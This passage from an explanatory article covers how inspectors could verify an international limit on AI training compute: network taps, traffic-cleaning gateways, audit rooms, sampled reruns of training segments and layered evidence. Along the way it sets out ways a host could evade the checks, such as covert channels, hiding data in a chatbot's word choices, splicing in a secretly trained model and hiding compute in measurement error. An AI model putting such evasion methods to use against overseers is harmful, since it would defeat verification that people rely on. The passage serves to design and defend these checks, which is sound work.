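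5. A final splitter shows the inspectors what the host sent on, so they can tell whether it changed anything.

The host could also try to smuggle information out in the parts of a data packet that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers. The gateway therefore overwrites those parts with random numbers that neither side can choose alone. Each side picks a number and gives the other its hash, and then both reveal their numbers. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match. They combine the two numbers by writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 1011 from the host and 0110 from the inspectors would give 1101. The numbers used in practice would be much longer, since anyone could guess a four-digit one from its hash.

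The two sides don't need a processor that they both trust, but they do both have to trust the optical parts, the walls and the guards. An undeclared cable or radio transmitter would defeat the gateway. Cankaya thinks that filters and jamming could reduce hidden channels to below a thousand bits a second, but that eliminating them is unrealistic. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the host could still send out nearly 11 megabytes a day, or several thousand pages of text. The host could therefore secretly use a forbidden model inside the building and send out its answers.

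### Where to rerun the work

Hashes show that the host has not changed its records, but somebody still has to examine them. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The host would send encrypted data to the centre, which would rerun some of the computations and give the inspectors only the results.

Cankaya would rather have a small audit room inside each host's data centre, so that secret data never leaves the site. The room would hold at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All three groups would receive the same data, and no result would leave the room unless their results matched.

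A single neutral centre would be easier to guard and could employ better staff, but a break-in there could expose every participant's secrets at once. Local rooms limit the damage, though each one is another place where something could leak. Cankaya notes that these rooms would need a much stricter standard than the AI servers, because they would contain both the inspectors' programmable computers and the host's models, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

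The inspectors also need powerful chips to rerun AI work, and these might come from the maker they distrust. Cankaya proposes pairing the fast chips with a small, simple computer that the inspectors trust. That computer gives the fast chips the inputs but not the result the host has claimed, then compares the answers itself. A rigged chip cannot simply return the claimed result, because it never receives it.

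### One training job

Cankaya's example is a single chatbot request. A training job is harder to check because the chips exchange far more data. To check an American job, Chinese inspectors could combine his system with Baker and colleagues' method of rerunning short segments of training, as follows.

Suppose a company in Texas says it trained a model on 10,000 Nvidia chips for 25 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training run used about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the imagined limit of 10²⁶.

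1. Before the job starts, the inspectors confirm that the 10,000 chips connect to the outside only through the gateway. The company hands over a hash of its training program and data.
2. The two sides generate a random number together, and the company uses it to set the untrained model's starting values. This prevents the company from starting with a model that it has already trained in secret.
3. Every 36 minutes, the cluster saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the partly trained model, to storage outside the gateway. The gateway hashes it on the way out. If each checkpoint is one terabyte, this averages 3.7 billion bits a second, which a typical data-centre link of 100 billion bits a second can carry.
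4. After 25 days there are 1,000 segments of training between checkpoints. The inspectors choose 30 at random.
5. The company puts the relevant checkpoints and training data into the audit room, whose computers confirm that they match the hashes from the gateway.
6. The computers start from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
7. If all 30 match, the inspectors learn only that they do. If one does not, they learn which hashes are in question.

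Rerunning 30 of the 1,000 segments takes 3 per cent of the original computing, so 300 equally fast chips could do it in another 25 days. If the company had falsified 100 segments, the inspectors would have about a 96 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them.

A company that cheats carefully might need to falsify only one segment. It could take a model trained elsewhere on forbidden data and splice it into the middle of an otherwise accurate record. Only the segment containing the splice would fail, and the inspectors would have a 3 per cent chance of choosing it. Baker and colleagues recommend also running a test that takes little computation on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's values.

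Honest reruns can also give slightly different answers, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. In one common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Thousands of chips working at once may add numbers in a different order each time. If inspectors allow for such differences, the host can hide information in them. Cankaya proposes having the host record everything that affects the order, including the chip type, software version and how it divided the work.

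Finally, the inspectors must check whether the cluster did anything else during the 25 days. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with the cluster's power use and capacity. If the chips ran at full power throughout but the declared job should have taken only 20 days, a fifth of the computing is unexplained. These estimates are imprecise. If they were accurate to within 5 per cent, the company could hide about 4 × 10²³ operations in the margin of error. That would be unimportant under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but it would be a serious gap if dangerous models could ever be trained with so little computing.

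### What people have built and tested

Many of the components exist, but the work published in 2025 and 2026 includes no test of a complete system against a determined host. Network taps are the most mature part. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University built a device in 2020 that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and similar equipment has worked at 100 billion bits a second. Neither the exchange's system nor the Rice device had to satisfy two rival states.

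Cankaya and colleagues ran their gateway only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. A real link is more than 2,500 times faster. They argue that purpose-built hardware would close the gap, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But they acknowledge that the design still needs practical testing, including attacks by specialists.

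They also identified a serious leak in their own design. The host could hide information in a chatbot's choice of words, at a rate of perhaps 0.1 bits for each word or word fragment. A cluster of 200,000 chips fully occupied with answering users could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. The host could also send information by faking hardware failures, but only at about a thousand bits a day.

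Exact reruns would close most of this leak, and researchers have made some progress on them. Cankaya built software that reproduces an AI chip's rounding and demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives repeatable results in a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. Cankaya ran a finished model, so the demonstration does not show that inspectors could exactly repeat a training segment on thousands of chips.

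According to Cankaya, the engineering company Amodo Design has compared different kinds of network tap and carried out early experiments on wiping memory. Inspectors would fill a computer's memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the computer returned them all quickly enough, it would have no room for a hidden program. Amodo is also studying whether glass splitters work reliably on the very fast links between AI chips. If they do not, inspectors may have to rely on the cables leaving the cluster.

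The host could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving that it ran a computation correctly without showing anyone the data. This would remove the need for audit rooms. But in one demonstration, researchers needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of about 2,000 words or word fragments through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya therefore treats such proofs as a backup plan until they become faster.

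Other parts are still only proposals. Cankaya knows of no one who has built the traffic-cleaning device in fixed circuits, which would be harder to hack than the programmable switch used at Rice. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of connecting two rival guarantee processors to later work. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for the neutral data centre among the research still needed.

Proposals for monitoring AI chips have optimistic timelines. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install external devices in as little as several months, and that inspectors could verify rules for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. The Springfields junction box only had to copy the output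 of a barcode scanner and a scale, yet nine years passed between the first planning and the field trial. Governments could move much faster with more money and urgency, but the AI equipment must do a harder job and withstand a stronger attacker.

### Evidence that fails for different reasons

Since each method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend using several that a cheat would have to defeat in different ways. They describe six "layers", each of which could eventually detect a violation without the others:

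- Security features in the AI chips record what the chips do, but a dishonest maker could falsify the record.
- Network taps record the data that chips exchange. They miss anything that travels by another route.
- Sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. A small hidden job could be lost in the measurement error.
- Whistleblower programmes give employees a safe way to report violations, which helps only if someone who knows is willing to talk.
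- Interviews may reveal inconsistencies, unless the staff lie well.
- National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host's cooperation, though other countries may be unable to check what they report.

Combining layers helps most when they do not share a weakness. Suppose taps and power sensors each miss a certain violation 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But if one contractor installed both, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the contractor secretly works for the host and has rigged both to miss the violation, the figure rises to nearly 14 per cent. Inspectors should therefore use different suppliers, factories and maintenance staff for each layer, as well as different technology.

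The three methods that rely on people are the easiest to start quickly because they need no new equipment. They could also expose tampering with the other layers. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally requires several approvals and that many employees would know about it. Training a leading model also involves many people; Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

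More layers also produce more false alarms. If the equipment checked a million records a day and one in a million failed by accident, inspectors would get an average of one false alarm a day. Cankaya warns that a cheat could dismiss a real discrepancy as a malfunction, and that treating every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. He wants the parties to test the system for common faults beforehand and agree on how much more the host must disclose after each unexplained failure.

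If the evidence remained inadequate, the parties could switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this whenever existing methods could not give enough assurance. Inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that the chips stayed off. Checking that a building draws no power is much simpler than checking what 10,000 chips are computing. But the owner would lose the use of hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a state could abuse the rule by always claiming that the evidence was inadequate.

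Checks on known chips would not reveal a data centre that inspectors do not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider hidden chips the most likely point of failure in an agreement as smaller clusters become capable of dangerous work. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but located only 15 per cent of the total in its survey of large data centres. A more thorough search would find many more. Satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

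### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The IAEA's rule of joining a project early applies strongly to AI chips, because nobody can rewire a chip once it has been made. An inspectorate that wanted a trusted security module would have to negotiate with Nvidia or Huawei while they were still designing the chip. It would have longer to arrange external equipment, but the time would still be limited. Adding authentication to finished systems at Rokkasho was expensive, which is a reason to doubt that fitting taps to existing data centres would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the hardware. Companies now planning data centres could reduce the cost by leaving space for inspection equipment and limiting the number of outgoing cables.

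Inspectors could also check a data centre's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, where it looks for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden server rooms and cables.

Independent keys suit external equipment well. A network tap, like an IAEA camera, could generate its own private key, and the inspectorate could issue its certificate without involving the AI chips' maker. This is much harder for the chips themselves, because their identity keys already come from the maker's certificate system.

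The IAEA's control of updates would also suit an AI inspectorate's taps and sensors, whose software would be simple and seldom change. The same rule would be far more disruptive for AI chips, because their owners depend on frequent updates for speed and security. A joint list of reference measurements comes closest to the IAEA's rule, but it would give a rival government's engineers a say in when an American or Chinese company could repair its own products.

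There are more than 14,000 advanced AI chips for every IAEA camera. The cameras have one purpose, and the agency helped to specify them and can test each one before installing it. A company designs an AI chip to be fast and profitable, and any security feature that slows the chip down or delays its release costs the company money. These differences favour putting the trusted equipment outside the chip, where the inspectorate can choose a simple design and needs far fewer devices.

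Trade secrets are also harder to protect when inspecting chips than when inspecting nuclear plants. A plant's operator may not want inspectors to know how much uranium it processes, but the IAEA can usually measure the uranium without learning how to copy the plant. Reviewing a chip's design means studying what gives its maker an advantage over competitors. If the reviewers work for a rival state, that state's own chip industry could benefit from what they learn.

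The small number of suppliers makes AI chips easier to count but harder to replace. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories, which would be much easier than searching for them later. But an inspectorate that distrusts the leading AI chips cannot replace them as it could a camera, because the host has already bought them for its own work.
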